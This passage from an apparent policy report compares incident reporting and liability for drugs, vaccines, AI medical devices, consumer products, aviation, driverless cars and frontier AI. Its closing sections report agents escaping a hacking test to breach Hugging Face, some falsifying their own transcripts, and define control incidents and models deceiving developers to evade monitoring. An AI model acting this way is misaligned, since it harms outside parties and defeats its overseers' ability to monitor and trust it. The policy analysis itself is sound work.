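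Voluntary reports were of little use here because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and a doctor who treats a heart attack has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. Health records can help, but they can also mislead. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain how this can happen with COX-2 inhibitors, the same type of drug. Doctors prescribe them to patients who are prone to stomach bleeding, so the drugs can appear to cause bleeding that would have happened anyway. Hammad and colleagues, who work for drug companies, add that such hidden differences between patients are an especially plausible explanation for small apparent effects.

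Small effects also cause difficulty in court. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 31 legal cases that examined whether claimants must show that a product at least doubled the risk. The reasoning is that a product that more than doubles the risk causes more than half of the cases among its users, so it more likely than not caused any particular one. In the placebo trial, Vioxx multiplied the risk by 1.92, so it caused about 48 per cent of the events among people taking it. A court that applied the test strictly would reject every claim, although nearly half of the victims would have been well without the drug.

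In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits. That was less than two years of the drug's sales at their 2003 level of about $2.5 billion, and between $35,000 and $55,000 for each extra case in Graham's estimate. Merck could afford to pay, so it was not judgment-proof. But in 2000 it faced a certain loss of sales if it withdrew the drug and an uncertain bill many years later if it did not. Because Merck had a duty to report, the regulator received the warning sign within a year of the drug's launch, but it then lacked both conclusive evidence and the power to require it.

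### Did stronger powers speed up detection?

Partly because of Vioxx, Congress passed a law in 2007 that let the FDA order companies to study a drug's risk after approval and to change its label. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after the new powers took effect. The FDA took a safety action within five years for 20.7 per cent of the earlier drugs and 14.4 per cent of the later ones. After adjusting for the types of drug, they found no statistically significant change in the time to the first action.

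Among drugs that had an action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The FDA may have found early problems faster, but this is weak evidence because it leaves out every drug whose problem took longer to emerge. The main estimate is also very uncertain. The data are consistent with anything from an 85 per cent shorter wait to a slightly longer one, so the study does not show that the powers failed.

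Doernberg and colleagues also found that actions came earlier for drugs whose makers had to do a further study as a condition of approval. Either the studies revealed problems sooner, or the FDA required them for drugs it already had doubts about.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing its use because six women had developed blood clots in the veins of the brain together with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One of the women had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses by then.

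No realistic trial could have measured a risk this small. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in the main trial, which could rule out only risks above roughly 1 in 7,300. One of them had a similar clot, but investigators did not attribute it to the vaccine at the time.

Six cases were enough to prompt a pause because the patients had clots in the veins of the brain together with low platelets, a combination far rarer than the clots alone. Six cases of the clots alone would have been only a weak signal. If ten people in a million have such a clot in an ordinary year, two or three would have one by chance in the fortnight after 6.8 million doses. Doctors also knew to look for the combination, because European regulators had linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine a few weeks before. Investigators found nine more cases during the pause, which regulators ended after ten days, adding a warning.

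Detection took six and a half weeks, compared with more than five years from launch to withdrawal for Vioxx. Some of the difference was due to attention that most drugs do not get. The whole country was watching the vaccination campaign, vaccinators had a legal duty to report serious events, and the authorities knew how many doses people had received.

### Vaccine makers and compensation schemes

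Johnson & Johnson faced little risk from lawsuits over these injuries because a 2005 law protects makers of emergency vaccines from almost all claims unless they engage in wilful misconduct. Injured people can instead apply to a taxpayer-funded government programme. In the model from earlier sections, *q* is close to zero, so expected damages give the maker almost no reason to take care.

Congress created a separate compensation scheme for routine childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits drove several makers out of the market. An injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and must apply to the scheme before suing. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for the awards. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law also bars lawsuits that blame a vaccine's design.

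These schemes can compensate victims more easily than a lawsuit would, but they do little to deter harm. A maker whose vaccine injures twice as many people pays the same tax per dose, as with the fixed tax on oil that pays for spills. A government could charge each maker according to the claims against it, but injuries are so rare that luck would greatly affect the bill.

The makers' remaining incentives come from customers and the regulator. These were considerable for Johnson & Johnson, since the FDA restricted its vaccine in 2022 and the vaccine never regained its place in the US market. The pause is good evidence that monitoring can find a very rare harm quickly when the maker faces hardly any liability. We cannot tell from it whether a maker that expected to pay damages would have designed or tested the vaccine differently.

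### Reports about AI medical devices

Medical devices that contain AI are a first test of whether this kind of monitoring works for software. Monitoring matters a great deal for these devices because they are often tested little before release. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices to a registered prospective trial.

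US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again, so the duty covers some near misses. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be connected to AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, account for 594 of them. The paper says the top few devices account for more than 98 per cent of the reports, but in its own breakdown the four largest product categories account for 82 per cent. Most devices had no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found reports for only about 5 per cent of the devices it examined.

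A device may have many reports because it is dangerous, widely used or made by a company that reports problems conscientiously. Babic and colleagues cannot tell which, since the database does not record how often each device is used. Basic facts are also missing more often for AI devices than for others.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
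| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The labels can also mislead. The database lists two deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter, but neither report suggested that the meter was responsible. A system for monitoring patients' heartbeats had only two reports, both filed as malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

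The TruDi system, which guides surgeons' instruments during sinus operations, shows how little one can conclude from a rise in reports. According to a Reuters investigation carried in Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the maker added AI in 2021. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more, about nine times as many a year, and at least ten patients had reportedly been injured. The AI may be at fault, or surgeons may have used the system more often. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. The system's current owner replies that the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong.

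Some errors cannot be detected from a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 per cent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. Detecting this error, or a gradual loss of accuracy as the device's patients change, requires comparing predictions with outcomes across the whole group. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months on significant changes to the training data and to where the device is in use.

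Recalls give a rough check on which problems the reports pick up. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matched 903 AI devices to the US reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no record in either source. Devices with a record were about ten times as likely to have been recalled as devices without one. This ratio overstates how well the records predict problems, since a European safety notice is often the maker's own announcement that it is correcting a fault.

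Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, roughly twice the share for comparable devices in general. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical testing were more likely to be recalled, so better testing might have found some of these faults before release. At the end of the study, 59 per cent of the recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

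Regulators have begun to adapt, but *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes laborious searches by hand that are necessary because device classifications have no codes for AI. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the head of ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, said in November 2026 that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. ECRI has also started to receive reports of AI problems through its own network.

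### What the developer of a hosted model can see

Monitoring a general-purpose model that runs on its developer's own servers avoids the worst weakness of drug monitoring. The developer can count every use and record what the model did, without waiting for doctors to send in reports. It can therefore calculate how often a failure happens and compare versions of the model or groups of users.

Reviewers examined such records from 1,469 consultations at clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used a language model for advice. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) reports that they found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, or 7.8 per cent, and that 67 of these recommendations ended up in the patient's final notes. Few of the 115 would have prompted anyone to file a report. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment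 failed. Developers also need to know what people did after receiving the model's advice, which logs of its output don't show. Users, victims and their families often have that information, and Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from all of them.

Rare failures are also hard to find in the logs. Suppose a model has a billion conversations, of which 1,000 contain a dangerous failure. If staff read a random 100,000 and find nothing, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 33,000, which would still allow up to about 30,000 failures. An automated monitor can check all billion. If it catches 99 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, it will find 990 failures among about a million false alarms, so staff would have to read roughly 1,000 alerts for each real failure. Further automated checks can shorten the list, but each one risks discarding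 some of the failures.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so evidence about its safety accumulates, but developers change AI systems often. Sebin and Sebin cite a study in which 45 per cent of radiology AI devices had received software updates, and note that records do not fully link updates to later problems. If a model has ten million uses a month without a disaster and its developer replaces it every month, the rule of three gives an upper bound on each version's risk of about 1 in 3.3 million per use. A year of use without a disaster for one unchanged model would lower that bound to 1 in 40 million. How much of the old evidence applies to a new version depends on how similar the versions are, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

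The rule also holds only if future uses resemble past ones. People who want a model to do harm will look for requests that defeat its safeguards, and they can repeat and share any that work. A billion ordinary conversations are poor evidence about what happens after someone finds such a request. Deliberate testing by experts is more informative about this risk, though nobody can test every method an attacker might invent.

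When people run private copies of an open-weight model, the developer has no logs to search and cannot withdraw the copies, whereas a drug company can recall a drug from pharmacies. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that people who adapt such a model may also damage its safety features. For these models, the authorities would have to rely on reports from victims and investigators, much as they do for medicines, but without knowing which product was involved.

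The greatest difference between medicines and AI systems is that medicines usually injure one patient at a time, so a regulator can act after six cases and protect millions of other people. A rare severe failure of an AI system could harm many people at once, so monitoring has to detect milder events beforehand to prevent it.

Drug researchers have one well-tested way to estimate the rate of harms far too rare for a trial to measure directly. The physician Hyman Zimmerman observed that when a drug damages the liver badly enough to cause jaundice, roughly one patient in ten dies or needs a transplant. Two such cases of jaundice among 3,000 trial patients therefore suggest about one death or transplant for every 15,000 users.

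The odd log-ins and blocked transfers in the earlier bank example are precursors of the same kind. A developer that found them in its logs would have good reason to investigate, but could not estimate how many such events to expect for each emptied bank. Zimmerman could estimate the ratio for liver damage because doctors had already seen many patients with jaundice and knew how many of them had died.

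## Incident reporting for consumer products, aircraft and driverless cars

A developer that hosts its own model can search the logs for warning signs, but a regulator may see only what the developer reports. A company under a reporting duty must therefore supply evidence that could lead to a recall, a fine or a lawsuit against it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out when a company will comply with such a duty.

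### When a company reports itself

In their model, a company that has caused harm can report it and pay a known amount, *r*. If it stays silent, the regulator has a probability *p* of finding out and then imposes a larger penalty, *s*. A company that cares only about its average costs will report if

*r ≤ p · s*.

Suppose a regulator has a 20 per cent chance of catching a company that hides a defect, and the company would pay $10 million if caught. Hiding the defect has an expected cost of $2 million, so the company reports it only if reporting costs less than that, including any recall, lost sales and lawsuits that follow from the report.

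The limit is slightly higher if a company that gets caught must pay for the recall and lawsuits as well as the $10 million penalty. It then reports if *r* is at most *p · s* / (1 − *p*), which is $2.5 million in this example. If the recall and lawsuits would cost $5 million, the company stays silent unless the chance of detection rises to one in three or the penalty rises to $20 million.

Kaplow and Shavell prove that adding self-reporting to a system of inspections can save money without changing how people behave. The regulator charges *p · s* to anyone who reports, which equals the average fine they would face if they stayed silent, so they have as much reason as before to avoid causing harm. But the regulator no longer needs to inspect those who report. Risk-averse companies also benefit, because they pay a fixed amount instead of risking a larger fine.

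The regulator still has to look for companies that don't report, since none would report if *p* were zero. It could attract more reports by charging less than *p · s*, but a company that expects to pay less for causing harm will take less care to avoid it. In the model, the harm is over by the time anyone reports it. When a dangerous product is still on sale, an early report can prevent further injuries, which may justify a larger discount.

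Lawsuits are harder to fit into such a scheme because the regulator does not control their cost. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details help prevent the next incident, but they also help a claimant or prosecutor. Reporting a near miss exposes the company to less liability because nobody has a claim for injury. However, nobody is likely to complain about a near miss either, so a company that hides one is less likely to be caught.

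### Three reporting systems

US reporting systems for consumer products, cars and aircraft differ in both the cost of reporting and the cost of silence.

| | Consumer products | Car makers' early-warning reports | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers must report. | Makers of vehicles and equipment must report. | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics may report. |
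| Trigger | Evidence of a breach of a safety rule, a hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Claims that a defect caused a death or injury; large makers also count complaints and warranty claims | Any unsafe event or situation, including a near miss |
| Deadline | 24 hours | Every quarter | None, but a reporter who wants protection from a penalty has ten days |
| Maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations | $17.15 million | About $139 million | None |
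| Use of the data | The regulator investigates and negotiates recalls. | The regulator looks for trends that justify an investigation. | NASA removes names, sends out warnings and publishes reports. |

### Consumer products

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The duty can arise before anyone is hurt. Mondaq's *CPSC Compliance* explains that a company must report once its information "reasonably supports" the conclusion that a product is unsafe in one of the ways the law lists. The CPSC's guidance is "when in doubt, report".

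Lawsuits can also trigger a report. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* describes a separate duty for manufacturers to report when at least three civil actions over the same product model, each concerning death or grievous injury, end in a settlement or a judgment for the claimant within a set two-year period. The regulator can then learn of some hazards that companies did not recognise themselves, but only after several people have been killed or badly hurt.

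The commission has tried to make reporting less legally risky for companies. Under its Fast Track programme, a company that starts a recall within 20 working days avoids a preliminary finding by commission staff that its product is hazardous. Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Product Safety Notification Requirements* (2008) describes an earlier scheme that protected participating companies from penalties for late reporting if they followed objective criteria for when to report.

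Even so, some companies have delayed reporting defects for years. According to Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal (2026), in *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting*, the bicycle-parts maker Shimano received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022 about cranksets that came apart during use. Dozens of riders complained of serious injuries, including broken bones. Shimano changed the design or manufacture nine times during those years but did not report the defect immediately as the law required. In March 2026 it agreed to pay $11.5 million.

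The appliance company Royal Sovereign, now permanently closed, paid far more relative to its size. *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) reports a civil penalty of about $16 million, the maximum at the time, followed by an $8 million fine and nearly $400,000 in restitution after the company pleaded guilty to a crime.

These cases show that the commission can severely punish companies for failing to report, but not how many companies escape detection or whether the penalties are large enough. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) gives the current maximum civil penalty as $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series. If a recall and the resulting lawsuits would cost $100 million, a company weighing only those costs and the $17.15 million penalty would report only if it thought the chance of detection was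 above 85 per cent. The threat of criminal charges lowers that threshold, as does the chance that further injuries will increase the company's eventual costs.

The chance of detection also depends on how well the regulator is functioning. The commission lost its quorum in 2025, and one of its last two members resigned that August after voting to delegate nearly all its authority to the chairman. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements* (2026) notes that no court had yet ruled on whether the delegation was legal. The commission still obtained two large penalties for late reporting in early 2026, the one against Shimano and one of $14.15 million against a maker of contaminated cleaning products.

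### Car makers' early-warning reports

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers and scores of people died. The law requires makers to send regular data to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Congress hoped NHTSA would notice a pattern of claims before a maker admitted to a defect. A maker must therefore report even claims it believes are wrong, which leaves it less room for judgment than section 15(b) does.

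NHTSA considers these reports inadequate for automated driving. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that makers do not have to report a death unless someone has alleged a defect, and that small makers do not have to report injuries at all. The reports do not identify vehicles with automated systems, and they arrive too late for NHTSA to investigate a crash while the evidence is fresh.

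Compliance and analysis have also been problems. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million for omitting 1,729 claims of death or injury and some warranty claims from its reports since 2003. Later that year, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that NHTSA did not verify that manufacturers' data were complete and did not follow standard statistical practice when analysing them. NHTSA had already missed a deadly defect in General Motors' ignition switches. The threat of a large penalty did little to improve Honda's reporting while the chance of detection was low, and even complete reports would have been of limited use without better analysis.

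### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and others to report such events, but many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or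 deliberate violations.

A pilot who broke a rule by mistake can therefore be better off reporting it than staying silent, even if no one is likely to find out. The limits on the protection help preserve the incentive to take care. But the system protects individuals, and an airline gains no protection from lawsuits when one of its pilots files a report.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because these goals favour opposite designs. A regulator that relies on voluntary reports will receive fewer of them if it also fines the people who send them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that separate systems may work better. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

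A study cited by Wei and Heim, one of the few to measure how many aviation incidents are reported, estimated that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of commercial aircraft's collisions with birds and other wildlife. Doctors report a far smaller share of adverse drug reactions. The wildlife reports came through at least ten additional channels, and air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of them. However, bird strikes are unusually easy to report because they often leave visible evidence and the crew is rarely to blame. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many embarrassing mistakes pilots disclose.

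NASA's system is good at showing how things go wrong but cannot measure how often they do, because reporting is voluntary and NASA does not know how many incidents go unreported. Its effect on accidents is also hard to measure. Flying became much safer after 1976, but aircraft, training and warning equipment improved over the same period.

### The standing order on driverless cars

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers both automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and more limited driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was in use during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it.

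NHTSA first relaxed its reporting deadlines for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). It relaxed the deadlines again in June 2025.

| Type of crash | 2021 deadline | 2023 deadline | 2025 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
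| An air bag inflates, with none of the above | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no report for driver assistance |
| Any other crash during automated driving | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, but companies can omit some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less |

NHTSA says it abandoned the one-day deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days and because most companies contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, it decided to leave the order unchanged. It expects reports on about 9,100 crashes a year, at a total cost to companies of about $2.4 million.

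The maximum penalty is much higher than that cost. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lists a maximum of $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company must report a crash even if it has not verified the facts, and hearing about the crash from a customer, a lawsuit or the press counts as knowing about it.

NHTSA can use the reports to spot repeated, similar crashes involving one system and open an investigation. But, as with AI medical devices, nobody can tell from the reports whose product is safest, because the order does not require companies to state how far their cars have driven.

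NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that companies differ in how much crash data they collect. Some cars send detailed data to the maker straight after a crash, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A maker that collects less data will therefore tend to report fewer crashes. Some crashes appear more than once in the reported data, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their written account of what happened.

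The order also leaves out most near misses, because a reportable event must involve a physical impact. Driverless cars have driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, which can endanger lives without causing a crash. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the government was also working on requirements for how such cars behave on the road. A regulator can therefore respond to events that companies don't have to report, but it has to learn about them in other ways.

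### Cruise's incomplete reports

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees spoke to NHTSA on a video call the next morning but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but the part showing the dragging did not play, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video later that day. But its written report, due within a day of the crash, omitted the dragging, as did its 11 October update. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November.

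By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had withdrawn Cruise's permission to operate without drivers, three weeks after the crash. Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country. About a month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

The financial penalties came later and were small. California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, and Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine that November. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the criminal charge if Cruise met its obligations for three years, including a new safety compliance programme. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million, several times the combined fines.

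NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days for at least two years on its software updates, its traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. Cruise had to state how many miles its cars drove in each postcode area, which the standing order does not require. When Cruise checked its earlier reports, it found four others that needed more detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

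Kaplow and Shavell's model does not explain the omission well. Cruise had already given NHTSA the video, so it could hardly expect to hide the dragging for long. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Higher penalties may do little to prevent such failures. Clear instructions about what a report must contain could help, as could a regulator that checks reports against the recordings.

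General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash and its aftermath were probably not the only cause.

### The verdict against Tesla

The best-known liability case over driver assistance arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

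In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports awards of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), and dozens of similar cases were under way.

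The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending and says the Chamber filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require makers to adopt safety features not standard in the industry.

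The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, this limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

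Even the lower figure would be a strong warning to makers of driver-assistance systems. The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee had taken his eyes off the road, so a maker cannot assume that a careless driver will bear all the blame. But the award does not oblige Tesla to change its cars, and the company may prefer to defend or settle future claims if that costs less than a redesign.

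### How fast and how strongly each mechanism acted

| Response | Time after the crash | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California acts against Cruise | 3 weeks | Loss of permission to run driverless cars in the state |
| Cruise recall | About 1 month | Software update for all 950 cars |
| NHTSA penalty against Cruise | 1 year | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Criminal case against Cruise | 13 months | $500,000 and a safety compliance programme |
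| *Benavides* verdict | 6 years and 3 months | About $243 million, subject to appeal |

The damages against Tesla were more than 100 times the fines against Cruise, but they took far longer. California's order for Cruise to stop was severe and came within weeks. The state could act that quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas Tesla could sell cars with Autopilot without a comparable permit.

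NHTSA moved more slowly against Autopilot. It opened an investigation in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. The recall came more than four years after the Key Largo crash but 20 months before the verdict. NHTSA opened another inquiry in April 2024 because crashes had continued after the recall update.

The Cruise and Autopilot cases suggest that a regulator's powers matter at least as much as how quickly it receives reports. California was able to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road without waiting for a court to find a defect. NHTSA had crash reports about Autopilot from 2021, but it needed more than two years to secure a recall and then had to examine whether the remedy worked.

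## Incident reporting for frontier AI models and the incidents of 2026

When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU and California already required frontier developers to report some incidents. OpenAI notified the EU. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI. Other incidents have since come to light, some months after they happened, and it is doubtful that developers had to report most of them to anyone.

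### The rules

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident", which the Commission takes to include serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office | No automatic publication | 3% of yearly sales |
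| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No automatic publication | Set by member states |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
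| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No automatic publication | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal process, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models, including control incidents and near misses | Immediately | Federal officials, through a channel still under design in October | Not settled | None in law |

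Article 73 covers systems with a particular sensitive use, such as sorting job applications. EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for most of these high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so this duty has had little practical effect so far. Article 55 is the relevant one for frontier developers. It has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

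California's duty depends on a narrow list. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.
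- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, her memo said the 72 hours would run from the developer's determination that a critical safety incident had occurred. A developer that took two months to make that determination could therefore still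 report on time. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

At the federal level, there is a demand for reports, but no statute requires them. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. Older rules cover some incidents for other reasons. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

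The White House tried to change this in October 2026. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. As Hoefer describes, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies then published voluntary practices with a much broader definition of an incident than any state's. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also want reports of near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

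The penalties differ as widely as the definitions. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a company that weighs only money reports an incident if reporting costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In California, a single $1 million penalty could justify a report costing at most $1 million, even if the company were certain to be caught. A developer with yearly sales of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, so a one in ten chance of getting caught would justify a report costing $60 million. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have the same duty to report in California, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they ignore it. Developers also care about their reputations, which may explain why some have reported incidents that the law probably did not cover.

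### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when a group of agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, report that there were roughly 1,200 agents and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents falsified the transcripts of their own actions. OpenAI announced the breach in July, reported it to the AI Office, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation.

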